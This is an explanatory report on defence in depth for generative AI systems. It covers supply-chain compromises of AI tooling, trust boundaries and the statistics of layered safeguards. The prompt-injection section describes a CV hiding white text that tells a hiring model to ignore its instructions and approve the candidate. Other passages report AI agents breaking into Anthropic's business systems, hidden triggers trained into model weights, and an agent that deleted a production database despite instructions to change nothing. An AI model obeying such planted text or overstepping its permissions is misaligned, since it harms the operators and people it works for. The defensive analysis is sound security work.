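# Defence in depth for generative AI systems with immature tools and complex supply chains

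## What a generative AI stack consists of and why one safeguard is not enough

Defence in depth is the practice of protecting a system with several different safeguards, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. Soldiers and nuclear engineers developed the idea long before anyone applied it to generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or code using a model trained on large amounts of data. An organisation that uses such a model also depends on software packages, data, servers, outside services and connected tools, most of which are new and made by others. Together with the model, these form the AI stack. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) places the security problem in this whole stack, not in the model alone. Faulty output from a model that only writes text can mislead its reader,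 but if the model has access to files, email and databases, the same output can also delete a record.

### The path of a request

Suppose a recruiter asks a company's hiring assistant whether a candidate meets the requirements for a post. The application first assembles a prompt, the text the model will read, from the operator's standing instructions, the recruiter's question, and anything useful from earlier conversations or company documents. A filter may then inspect the prompt. Filters, which vendors often sell as "guardrails", are classifiers or rules that check what enters or leaves a model.

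The application then sends the prompt to an AI gateway, such as LiteLLM, a popular open-source one. Many organisations buy from several model providers, each with its own interface and keys, and a gateway lets their programmers send every request to one address. It picks the provider, attaches the right credential (a key, token or password that lets its holder act as a person or a program) and forwards the request. Researchers at the security company Sonatype, cited in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), point out that software in this position often has access to keys and other secrets, so an attacker who compromises it does not need to break into the providers.

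At the far end, an inference server loads the model and uses it to answer requests. The provider may run this server, or the organisation may run its own with open-source software such as vLLM or Ollama. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are fixed during training. The server splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), uses the weights to compute a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

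In the recruiter's case, the model has not yet seen the candidate's CV, so its first output is probably a request to use a tool, giving the tool's name and the candidate's reference number in a fixed format. The model cannot fetch the CV itself. An ordinary program reads the request, calls the tool with whatever credentials the organisation has granted, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt through the gateway again. A model that can act through tools in this way is called an agent. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a model with a memory of earlier interactions and tools for things like email, web browsing and datasets.

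Many tools connect through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Small programs called MCP servers use it to list the functions and documents they offer. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) covers 19,388 MCP servers with 177,436 tools. Any developer can upload and register a server, as *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) notes, and the same directories list servers from big companies and hobbyists.

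On the second pass, the model's prompt mixes the operator's instructions with the CV, which was written by an applicant with an interest in the outcome. The model then produces a verdict, which may go through another filter before the recruiter reads it.

### The path of an artefact

The supply chain is the set of people, organisations and build steps that produce the components of the stack. vLLM's supply chain is a good example because *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) describes the project's release process from the inside.

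When a contributor proposes a change to the code, light automatic checks run immediately. Once a senior contributor thinks the change is ready, it goes to the build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes the software. The pipeline chooses the relevant tests from a suite of 266 jobs and runs them on machines that several partner companies supply and in some cases manage. Every second Monday, a release manager picks the version of the code with the best results, and the team tests release candidates further for speed and accuracy. The pipeline then turns the candidate that passes into seven Python packages and eleven container images, each of which bundles a program with what it needs to run.

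These packages go to public registries, where other organisations' build pipelines download them, often without anyone looking at them. The receiving organisation combines the package with its own code and starts a server, which loads a model file. That file commonly comes from a different registry, Hugging Face, and a different author.

vLLM also depends on packages that its own team did not write. Luu recounts tests that passed on a Monday and crashed on the Wednesday, though no relevant code had changed. FlashInfer, one of those packages, had released a new version, and the build had picked it up automatically. The team now uses pinning, which fixes each dependency to one exact version, including the dependencies of dependencies. That episode was an accident, but malicious code can travel the same way, as it did through LiteLLM in March 2026 and again in October, when, as LiteLLM (2026)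 acknowledged, the project's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the harmful version. The signature was genuine. It showed which pipeline had made the package, and the pipeline was what the attacker had taken over.

### Defence in depth and its four kinds of layer

A layer is one safeguard that prevents, detects, limits or repairs a compromise. For example, four layers can protect a server against a malicious release of a gateway package. A rule against installing releases until they are a few days old prevents some infections. If the gateway normally contacts only three model providers, an alarm that goes off when it contacts an unknown address detects an infection that got through. Giving the gateway keys that work only for those three services limits the reach of the compromise, meaning everything an attacker can read or do after taking over one component. Revoking the keys and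 rebuilding the server from a clean copy repairs the compromise.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use nearly the same division when they define a defence as a preventive, detective, corrective or compensating control. Layers can extend beyond software. The glossary of the US standards institute NIST describes *defense-in-depth* as a strategy that integrates people, technology and operations. Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth*, a collection of national definitions, includes a plainer one, the use of several layers to guard against the failure of a single component.

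The term "defence in depth" comes from the First World War. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, the commission's historian Thomas Wellock writes that the French and German armies built deep systems of connected trenches and strong points so that an enemy who broke the front line would still be stopped. Engineers at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, borrowed the metaphor. Their "lines of defense" ran from trained operators and sealed fuel rods to a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the people in it. The phrase seems to have entered nuclear work in 1958, and Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a 1965 letter to Congress. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) sets out five levels: prevent abnormal operation, control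 it and detect failures, control the accidents that designers foresaw, manage severe accidents, and reduce the harm outside the plant. Prevention takes priority because a plant is harder to predict once it has left its normal state. The agency still used the five levels in its *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024).

The psychologist James Reason developed the best-known picture of defence in depth over about ten years, under the direct influence of John Wreathall (*Good and bad reasons*, 2020). Reason's *Human error* (2000) describes each defence as a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, and an accident happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Reason traces the holes to two sources. Active failures are slips and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the system, and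 usually have short-lived effects. Latent conditions result from earlier decisions by designers, builders and managers, and can lie dormant for years. Specific active failures are hard to foresee, but a team can look for latent conditions and remove them before an accident happens.

### What "immature" means here

AI tooling is full of latent conditions. This report calls them "immature" as shorthand for five specific properties, and the word does not imply that the engineers are careless. vLLM's pipeline, for example, ran 13 million minutes of test jobs in June 2026 alone.

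Generative AI tools change often. vLLM has released a new version every two weeks since November 2025, and its developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026. Version 0.20.0, released in May, needed two emergency patches within days. LiteLLM announced in April 2026 that it would use its minor version numbers for weekly releases. Connected tools change too, and the 515 MCP servers in *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) had an average of 18 historical versions each. Luu gives good reasons for the fast schedule, including that fixes reach users sooner and that a fault is easier to trace among 500 changes than among several thousand. But a downstream security team's review of one version is out of date two weeks later.

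*Insecure defaults.* Ollama has no built-in authentication. A normal installation accepts connections only from the same computer, but the standard recipe for its official container image opens it to the network, and many tutorials tell users to do the same. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, probed the public internet every day for a year and found 16,059 addresses answering on the last day, 13 February 2026. They found 152,137 addresses over the whole year, but that total is a weaker guide to the number of machines, since about a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day. For five known vulnerabilities, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the affected addresses ever moved to a repaired version in place. *InferD* (2026) attributes this kind of exposure to AI serving software makers' habit of assuming a trusted network and leaving the operator to provide one. The vLLM documentation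 page *Security* describes traffic between the machines of a vLLM cluster as "insecure by default" and in need of an isolated network.

Individual developers maintain some parts of a generative AI stack. *Exposed by Design*, a security assessment of MCP servers from August 2026, produced 68 vulnerability advisories in about ten weeks. Most of the servers' developers were individuals, and many had no security contact or procedure for receiving reports. Some fixed the problem within 24 hours, others did not reply for weeks, and some had abandoned code that was still running in public. Engineers from NVIDIA, Google and Red Hat work on vLLM, but an application that connects a vLLM server to one person's spare-time project depends on both.

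Generative AI has few settled standards. The European standards body ETSI has published baseline security requirements for AI systems, TS 104 223, but developers lack an agreed way to make an application obey its rules. Baracaldo surveyed the methods in use and concluded in September 2026 that "there is no single enforcement mechanism", and that the rules for one application are scattered across the model's training, its filters, the code that steers the agent and ordinary access controls, with no single view of them all. Practitioners also use the word "policy" to mean different things.

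A reviewer can follow what a program does by reading its source code, but nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights. Someone who has tampered with the weights may have trained in a hidden trigger, a phrase or pattern that switches on behaviour never seen in ordinary use. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's 2026 survey lists hidden triggers among the risks of packaged models, alongside defences such as signatures, reproducible builds, isolated loading, dependency scans and documentation. These defences all concern where a file came from or what surrounds it while it runs, and none of them lets a reviewer learn from the file how the model will behave.

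### Prompt injection and the British argument

Prompt injection would remain a large weakness even in a stack with no software bugs. It is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. In the recruiter's example, the candidate could hide a line in the CV, in white text on a white page, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, requires no access to the hiring system because the system fetches the text itself.

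The CV example comes from David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who publishes without a surname. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025, David C disputes a comparison between the two attacks that many security professionals find natural.

SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into an input such as the name field of a web form. A carelessly written program pastes the field into its own command, and the database executes the attacker's SQL along with the programmer's. This closely resembles the doctored CV, because in both cases data acts as an instruction.

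SQL injection, though, can be prevented with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command containing placeholders and supplies the user's input separately, so the database engine never interprets that input as a command. This works because databases already treat commands and stored values as different things, so programmers only had to keep them separate.

A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. The operator's instructions, the recruiter's question and the candidate's CV all arrive as one sequence of tokens, and the model computes the next token from all of them. Developers can train a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, mark outside text with special tags, or try to detect attacks. David C argues that these methods impose a distinction on a technology that does not contain it. He therefore thinks it "very possible" that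 nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection.

David C also compares a language model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so the sensible aim is to reduce both the likelihood of a successful attack and its impact.

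To reduce the likelihood of an attack, he recommends marking outside content as data. He warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword a sentence endlessly. To limit the impact, he assumes the worst case, in which an attacker who controls the text may be able to do anything the model's tools can do. The important safeguards are therefore deterministic controls, which are rules enforced by ordinary code outside the model that give the same answer every time. One such rule, which he credits to an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model handling a party's text should have only that party's privileges. For example, a company wouldn't let a job applicant operate its email system, so a model reading the applicant's CV should not have the email tool. He also wants developers to log tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts and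 the failed ones leave traces.

David C writes that if a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after these steps, it may not be a good use for a language model. This is unusual advice from a security agency, and it follows from them. If the weakness cannot be fixed and the worst outcome is unacceptable, the organisation has to remove the dangerous tool or decline the project.

The argument is based on principle, without measurements, and is more cautious than some coverage suggested. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reported it as saying that detection, training and marking are "doomed to failure", but the original text recommends marking as a way to make attacks harder. The weakest point is the step from "the model has no built-in distinction" to "the model cannot learn one". Better training might well teach a model to respect the boundary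 nearly always. That would still be a probabilistic control, meaning a safeguard that can sometimes fail, and an attacker who can send a thousand CVs needs only one to succeed. So the practical advice holds even if future models become much harder to fool. The history of SQL injection is not reassuring either. Attackers were using it in the 1990s, it peaked around 2010, and even with a complete fix available, it took about a decade of breaches before better habits made it rare.

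### Why layers, and what they do not promise

Faulty components and a model that can be misled need different remedies. Pinning a package to a trusted version doesn't protect against the hidden line in the CV, and a gateway can still leak its keys when a filter catches that line. Prevention will sometimes fail in both cases, because the components change faster than anyone can review them and the model can go wrong even when every component works as intended. A team therefore needs several kinds of safeguards in several places, and must put more effort into limiting and repairing damage than it would for older, more stable software. Baracaldo describes an agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Those instructions were the only safeguard, and an account without permission to delete would have prevented the deletion, whatever caused the mistake.

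However, the number of layers does not show how safe a system is. The IAEA calls the independence of the levels a key element of defence in depth. It gives particular attention to fire and flooding, because one such event can both cause an accident and disable the equipment meant to deal with it. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several layers fail through one shared weakness. This can happen in many ways in an AI stack. For example, if the input filter, the output filter and the model all receive their credentials from one gateway, an attacker who takes over the gateway can bypass all three. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* similarly argues that a plant's fences, sensors and doors are not independent layers, because they only detect or delay intruders and achieve little without a response force.

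Reason's model can also mislead here. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* observes that it stresses randomness rather than deliberate action. Holes that move at random seldom line up, but an attacker looks for them and tries again when one closes. A low overall risk calculated by multiplying each safeguard's small chance of failure therefore assumes that nobody is deliberately looking for the holes.

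New layers also add software that attackers can compromise. In March 2026 the group behind that month's LiteLLM attack also compromised Trivy, a security scanner used to find dangerous code. Steve Wilson of the security company Exabeam told Infosecurity Magazine that security for AI will not come from "magical layers of protection" but from discipline, monitoring and containment. Monitoring and containment are themselves layers, which detect attacks and limit their damage, so Wilson is objecting to products that promise to stop every attack. David C gives buyers the same warning.

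The IAEA's rule for reactors is that having several elements of defence does not justify continuing to operate when one is missing. Under the same rule, the hiring assistant would stop reading strangers' CVs whenever the filter service went down, until the service was restored.

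## Listing the components and marking where trust changes

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads their mail and documents, answers questions about them and sends email on request. A small model downloaded from Hugging Face sorts incoming messages by urgency. For anything harder, the application builds a prompt and sends it through an AI gateway to a large model hosted by an outside provider. The company's purchasing records cover the provider and the document store, but not the gateway, the mail connector or the sorting model, because those were free. To find every component, the security team has to follow a request from the mailbox to the reply, then trace each piece of software back to its maker.

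| Component | Supplier | How it is updated | Credentials held | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant application | The company's developers, plus public packages | Build pipeline, after each approved change | Gateway key; access to both connectors | Staff mail and documents; outgoing email |
| Mail connector (an MCP server) | One individual's open-source project | By hand, when someone remembers | Token to read and send staff mail | Every mailbox; any address in the world |
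| Document connector | Document store's vendor | By the vendor, at any time | Read-only token | All shared documents |
| AI gateway | LiteLLM, open source | New container image each month | Keys for two model providers | Prompts and answers of every AI project in the company |
| Hosted model | Outside provider | By the provider, at any time | None of the company's | Every prompt sent to it; its answers can request tools |
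| Sorting model | A stranger's upload on Hugging Face | Only when the company downloads a new file | None | Text of all incoming mail |
| Inference server | vLLM, open source | New container image each month | None | Incoming mail; the internal network, unless a firewall blocks it |
| Build pipeline | Code-hosting company, plus outside add-ons | By the host and the add-ons' authors | Deployment keys | Every server that runs the company's code |

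An ordinary software inventory would stop at the third column. To fill in the last two columns, the team has to check what each account can do, because a tool's setup instructions may ask for more access than the tool needs. Any safeguard the company adds later, such as the Trivy scanner, also needs a row.

### What to ask suppliers

In March 2026 New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and the cyber security agencies of seven other countries issued joint guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. The agencies sort an AI supply chain into five classes of component and, for each risk, give a "key question" that buyers can put to their suppliers.

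- **Data.** Where does the training data come from, and how does the supplier check its quality? How does it know that nobody has tampered with the data? How does it limit the damage if someone extracts the data from the finished model?
- **Models.** How does the supplier verify that a saved model file is not compromised, that nobody has maliciously altered the model, and that the file hides no malware? How does the model cope with unusual inputs?
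- **Software.** How does the supplier make sure that libraries and other dependencies add no vulnerabilities?
- **Infrastructure and hardware.** How does it keep the attack surface small, including the drivers and firmware of specialised AI chips?
- **Third-party services.** How does it avoid risk from another company's poor security?

Seven of the ten risks concern data and models, because the agencies concentrate on what is specific to AI. The assistant's risks are distributed differently. The company trains no models, and its gateway and mail connector both fall under software, which gets only one question.

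Suppliers can also easily answer the questions with a paragraph of reassurance, so a buyer will learn more by asking for something it can check, such as the hash of a model file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) or the number of hours the supplier has to report a breach. The agencies give more concrete advice on contracts, suggesting audit rights, limits on using the customer's data for training, continuity requirements and a written division of responsibilities. Without that division, the company and the provider may each assume that the other is watching for stolen keys.

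Nobody has a contract with the stranger who uploaded the sorting model. For free components like this one, the company has to answer the agencies' questions through its own checks and tests, or accept that it does not know the answers.

### The AI bill of materials

The eight agencies also tell organisations to require and maintain an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, software and services in an AI system. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published 50 elements, grouped into seven clusters, that such a list should contain at minimum. The table gives a shortened entry for the assistant.

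| Cluster | What it records | Entry for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (10 elements) | The list itself: author, tool, format, date, signature | Written by the security team; version 1.3; generated after the build; signed |
| System-level properties (9) | The whole system, its parts and the data moving between them | Staff assistant 2.4; mailbox → sorting model → application → gateway → hosted model, and back; provider logs prompts for 30 days |
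| Models (13) | Each model's producer, version, hash, training and limits | Sorting model: hash recorded, fine-tuned from a named open model. Hosted model: provider's version name, hash unknown |
| Datasets (10) | Origin, content, sensitivity and licence | Sorting model: public collection of labelled emails, includes personal data. Hosted model: unknown |
| Infrastructure (2) | Software and hardware needed to run the system | vLLM version, container software, chip drivers; link to a hardware list |
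| Security properties (4) | Controls, certificates, sources of vulnerability information | Staff login, encrypted connections; no certificate; links to LiteLLM and vLLM advisories |
| Key performance indicators (2) | Security test results and operating figures | Uptime 99.5%; no test yet of resistance to manipulation |

The company cannot compute a hash for the hosted model because it never receives the file. The G7 group tells authors to write "unknown" in such cases, which is useful because it records that the company cannot independently confirm which model answered its requests.

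The G7 list is voluntary and describes an AI bill of materials as "not sufficient" by itself. A bill of materials becomes useful when a company connects it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories, so that a new warning about vLLM immediately identifies every system running the affected version. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), France's security agency, ANSSI, says it expects the list to change as AI develops.

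Allan Friedman, who led work on software bills of materials at the US cyber security agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, liked many of the clusters. But he said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* that many are "hard to measure or even hard to define" consistently across organisations. His criticism applies much more to a model's "robustness", where two companies can choose different tests and both report 90%, than to a file's hash, which is the same whoever computes it. A buyer can automate checks on hashes, versions and identifiers now, and should treat the rest as the supplier's own description.

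For a defender, the larger gap is that none of the 50 elements records which credentials a component holds. The group also considered adding a separate element for a system's level of autonomy, which would help to estimate the impact of a compromise, but decided against it. Two assistants could therefore have almost identical bills of materials even if one can only draft email and the other can also send it. The last two columns of the company's own inventory fill that gap.

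An AI bill of materials supplements the ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM), for which CISA and 17 partner organisations issued new rules in July 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds no elements specific to AI and refers readers to the G7 text. It adds a hash and a licence for every component, a signature by the SBOM's author, and a note of whether the SBOM was generated before, during or after the build. Authors must also state whether a missing item is unknown or deliberately withheld. This distinction would make the "unknown" entry for the hosted model's datasets more precise, since the provider presumably knows what it trained on.

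The rule on coverage changed most. The 2021 version covered only top-level dependencies. The new one covers all components, including dependencies of dependencies, so that a company can conclude it is unaffected when a flaw is reported in a package that isn't listed. Each software version also needs a new SBOM, which for vLLM means at least one every two weeks. This is practical only if the build pipeline generates them.

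### Drawing trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a line between two parts of a system where the receiving part should check what arrives, because someone less trusted may have written it. To find the boundaries, the team turns the data-flow entry in the bill of materials into a diagram, with a box for each component and an arrow for each movement of data, code or instructions. For each arrow, the team asks who could have written its content and what the receiver could do if that content were hostile. If those people include anyone the company would not trust with the receiver's powers, the team draws a boundary across the arrow.

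In the assistant's diagram, a line marking a change in trust crosses the arrow from the mailbox to the prompt, because anyone can send email to the mailbox even though the mail server controls who can read it. The arrow from documents to the prompt needs the same line if customers or contractors can edit the documents.

Another trust boundary lies between the inference server in the company's data centre and the model file it loads. The file came from a stranger, who may have put harmful code in it or trained harmful behaviour into the weights. There are similar boundaries between the public package registries and the build pipeline, and between the company and the model provider. Traffic with the provider needs checks in both directions, since confidential text goes out and tool requests come back.

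The trust boundary between the hosted model's answer and the application that acts on it is the easiest to overlook, because both seem to belong to the assistant. The answer depends on everything in the prompt, including the stranger's email. Under David C's rule about privileges, the application therefore has to treat a request to send mail as though the stranger might have made it.

An ordinary network diagram would leave out most of this, because it would show the mailbox, the sorting model and the application behind one firewall, with no boundaries between them.

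### Ranking components by reach

The same diagram can show which components deserve attention first. The team now draws an arrow from A to B whenever an attacker who controls A could read B or change what B does. The reach of a compromise of A is everything the team can get to by following arrows from A, through any number of steps. For a system this small, the team can do this on a whiteboard.

The build pipeline comes first, because whoever controls it can replace the code on every server and collect each server's credentials.

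The gateway comes second, even though it holds no credentials for mail or documents. An attacker who controls it can read every prompt, including excerpts from staff mail, and change the answers on their way back. If a forged answer asks for the mail tool, it looks genuine to the application, which would then fetch or send messages with its own valid token. The attacker can therefore reach the mail connector, two steps away, as well as the providers' keys and the prompts of every other AI project in the company. Gateways also have a record of serious vulnerabilities.

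The application ranks just below, since its reach is similar but limited to one project. The hosted model's provider could also forge answers, though it sees only the requests that the gateway sends to it. The mail connector can read and send all staff mail but cannot access the documents. The inference server's rank depends on a single firewall rule, which determines whether it can open connections to the rest of the network. If it can, it belongs near the top. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the server can read and mislabel incoming mail but has no direct way to send it anywhere. The read-only document connector comes last, although a company with valuable documents might reasonably rank it higher.

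Reach measures how bad a compromise would be, but the team still has to judge how likely one is. The mail connector may well deserve attention before the provider, because one person maintains it in their spare time, while the provider may employ hundreds of security staff.

The diagram should also include people outside the company. An arrow leads from anyone with an email account to the mailbox, then through the prompt, the model's answer and the application to the mail connector. An outsider could use this path to reach every document and mailbox that the assistant can, without compromising any component in the table.

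### What inventories miss

Even a careful inventory leaves out components. Indirect dependencies are the most familiar example. A list that named vLLM but not FlashInfer would not have helped anyone explain the crash that Luu describes. Full coverage under the new SBOM rules should include packages like FlashInfer, but it can still miss code that developers copy by hand from other projects. CISA and its partners advise listing copied code as a separate component, because the copy keeps any flaws of the original. Tools that analyse the finished program can find some of the omitted components.

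A hosted model can change while its row in the inventory stays the same. CISA and its partners acknowledge that online services change so often that sending a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the sender and the receiver. The company can ask its provider for fixed version names and advance notice of changes. It can also run the same test messages through the assistant every week. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend periodic tests and treat unexpected differences as a possible sign of tampering or drift. These tests will catch a change in how the model sorts invoices, but they are unlikely to catch a hidden trigger that none of the test messages contains.

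Staff also install tools that no build pipeline records. On 29 October 2026 an attacker placed an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. The copy stayed there for about 11 hours and tried to install a backdoor on developers' computers. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, at most 5,000 users received it. A developer who installed it could have exposed their company's deployment keys from a laptop not listed in the assistant's inventory.

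That attack began at one of Cursor's suppliers, Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. Fireworks exposed a key that Cursor had issued to it. The attacker used the key to copy recordings of coding sessions, some of which contained credentials. The attacker used those credentials to get into several of Cursor's business tools, then used a stolen internal credential to access the marketplace.

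*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes one breach that Fireworks discovered on 6 October and another later that month, in which attackers reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider. The affected customers included Notion, which makes software for shared documents. Attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, according to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026). A company that kept its documents in Notion might never have heard of Fireworks or its cloud provider.

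Large AI developers have the same problem. If the assistant's hosted model is Claude, Anthropic is the company's supplier, and the vendors of the software Anthropic's sales and personnel staff use are its supplier's suppliers. On 26 October 2026 Cathedral, a months-old security start-up, disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems through such software in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. By Cathedral's account, the agents reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

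Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, along with contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners. It said that they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

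*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, adds that Anthropic said Cathedral first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Post's invitation. He judged the findings significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but he called the underlying problem common and difficult.

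Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs went further in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, saying that a company's security is "capped by the weakest vendor", whatever its own engineers do. That is too strong if Anthropic's account is right, because Anthropic's own monitoring shortened the intrusion and its most sensitive systems stayed out of reach. But Cathedral says it held back, so a thief might have taken more than its agents touched. Neither side has named the vendors or the flaws, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the intrusion was limited by Anthropic's defences and how much by Cathedral's restraint.

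The company with the assistant cannot inspect Anthropic's personnel software or Fireworks's cloud provider. It can ask each supplier which subcontractors handle its data, and require by contract that the supplier report incidents at those firms too. It can also list the credentials it has issued to others, as well as those its own components hold. For Cursor, such a list would have included a read-only key to a store of coding sessions, most of them from 2025. Deleting the old sessions might have removed the credentials that the attacker used next.

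## Choosing layers and estimating what they add together

After finishing its inventory, the company has to decide which safeguards to put around the assistant. Suppose it worries most about emails with hidden instructions. It already runs a filter on incoming mail, and a vendor offers a checker that reviews each action the model requests before the application carries it out. In tests, the filter and the checker each miss one attack in ten. The company's security lead multiplies the two rates and concludes that only one attack in a hundred will get past both.

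This is correct only if the two products fail independently, meaning that an attack the filter has missed is no more likely than any other to fool the checker. If exactly the same attacks fool both, one attack in ten still gets through and the checker adds nothing.

### A formula for two layers

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, take a formula from research on software reliability and apply it to a pair of intrusion detectors. It works for any two layers:

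P(both miss) = p1·p2 + Cov(m1, m2)

Here m1 and m2 are the two layers' miss rates on a given attack, which differ from one attack to the next, and p1 and p2 are the averages of those rates over all the attacks that arrive. The last term is the covariance, which is the average of (m1 − p1) × (m2 − p2) over the same attacks. It is positive if the layers tend to miss the same attacks and negative if each tends to catch the attacks that the other misses. The chance that both layers miss is therefore the product of their average miss rates plus a correction for the weak spots they share.

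For example, suppose a tenth of the attacks are hard because the hidden instructions read like an ordinary request from a colleague. The filter misses 82% of these and 2% of the rest, or 10% of all attacks. The table shows what four checkers would add.

| Checker | Misses, hard attacks | Misses, other attacks | Misses, average | Both layers miss | Both miss, if the attacker sends only hard attacks |
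|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weak spots as the filter | 82% | 2% | 10% | 6.8% | 67% |
| Same weak spots, half the misses | 41% | 1% | 5% | 3.4% | 34% |
| Equally good against everything | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.0% | 8.2% |
| Opposite weak spots | 2% | 10.9% | 10% | 0.36% | 1.6% |

For the checker with the same weak spots, the covariance is 5.8 percentage points, so the true joint rate is almost seven times the 1% that multiplication predicts. For the checker with opposite weak spots, the covariance is about −0.64 percentage points, so the joint rate is lower than independence predicts. That rate is also a ninth of the joint rate for the checker with half the misses, although a buyer comparing average scores would choose the checker with fewer misses.

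The last column matters because the averages depend on the mix of attacks, which the attacker chooses. An attacker who has worked out which emails are hard will send only those. Even the checker that is equally good against everything, and so has zero covariance, then lets 8.2% through.

The formula assumes that the two layers fail independently on any specific attack. Littlewood and Strigini make this more plausible by including the circumstances in the description of the attack, so that "this email during a network overload" counts as a different attack from the same email on a quiet day. They also give an upper limit on the combined miss rate that doesn't need the assumption. It is the average, over all types of attack, of the miss rate of whichever layer is better against each type. For the filter and the checker with opposite weak spots, the limit is 2%, however closely their failures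 coincide within each type. For the pair with the same weak spots, it is 10%, so the checker is not guaranteed to help.

To use any of this, the company needs each layer's results by type of attack and both layers' verdicts on the same emails. Many systems stop at the first block, which leaves no record of what the next layer would have done, so the test has to run every layer to the end. The test also has to include many attacks. A pair of layers that lets 1% of attacks through still has about a 5% chance of stopping 300 test attacks in a row.

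### Separate authors, shared mistakes

In the 1980s, some software engineers tried to make critical systems more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on the answer. They assumed that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes, which other engineers disputed.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all of them on a million random cases. Six never failed, and the others gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual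 failure rates imply that more than one program would have failed in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed together.

The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer overlooked the same special case in checking whether three points lie on a line. Programs from different universities failed on the same inputs, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson warned that they had studied one small program, and that their result showed the method may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, not that it is useless.

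Two theoretical models explain how this happens. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the teams work in the same way, so every version has the same chance of failing on a given input. The covariance then equals the variance of that chance across inputs. This variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate. The top row of the table is an example. In Littlewood and Miller's model, teams can use different methods, each with its own difficult inputs, so the covariance can be negative, as in the bottom row.

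Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways of making layers different. Designers can separate them, such as by running the filter and the checker on different machines with different credentials. They can force diversity by building the two with different methods, or tailor it by choosing a checker that is strong against the attacks the filter tends to miss. Separation can at best make the layers fail independently, and it usually falls short of that. The other two approaches can in principle do better, but tailoring requires the company to know where its filter is weak.

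### Measurements on AI safeguards

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards for agents fail together. The test set contained 1,119 actions that an agent might request, 560 of which should be blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed text patterns. The others were "judges", general-purpose language models that read the action and return a verdict.

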